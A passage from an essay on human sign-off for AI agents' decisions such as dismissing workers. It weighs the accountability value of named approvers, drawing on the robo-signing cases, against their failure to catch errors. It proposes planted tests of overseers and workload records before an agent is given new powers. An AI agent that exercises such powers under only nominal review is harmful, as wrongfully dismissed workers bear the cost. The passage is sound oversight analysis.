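Defenders of approval can reply that a named approver is valuable even if they catch few errors. A worker who was wrongly dismissed can ask the approver for an explanation, and a court can question them under oath. In the robo-signing cases, the signatures failed as a check, but they let homeowners' lawyers question Stephan about how he worked, and his answers helped expose the practice. If software had filed the statements unsigned, the lawyers would have had nobody to question. An approver who expects such questions also has a reason to read the file.

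That is a good reason to keep a name on each decision, but it doesn't answer Green's main point. Knowing later who approved a dismissal doesn't prevent a wrongful one, and an officer with 1.2 seconds per case can't fairly be held responsible for the result. The owners should therefore record who set the officers' workload as well as who approved each request. They should also run the planted tests before giving an agent a new power. If the officers miss most of the wrongful dismissals in a trial, the agent shouldn't get the power to dismiss anyone, with or without approval.
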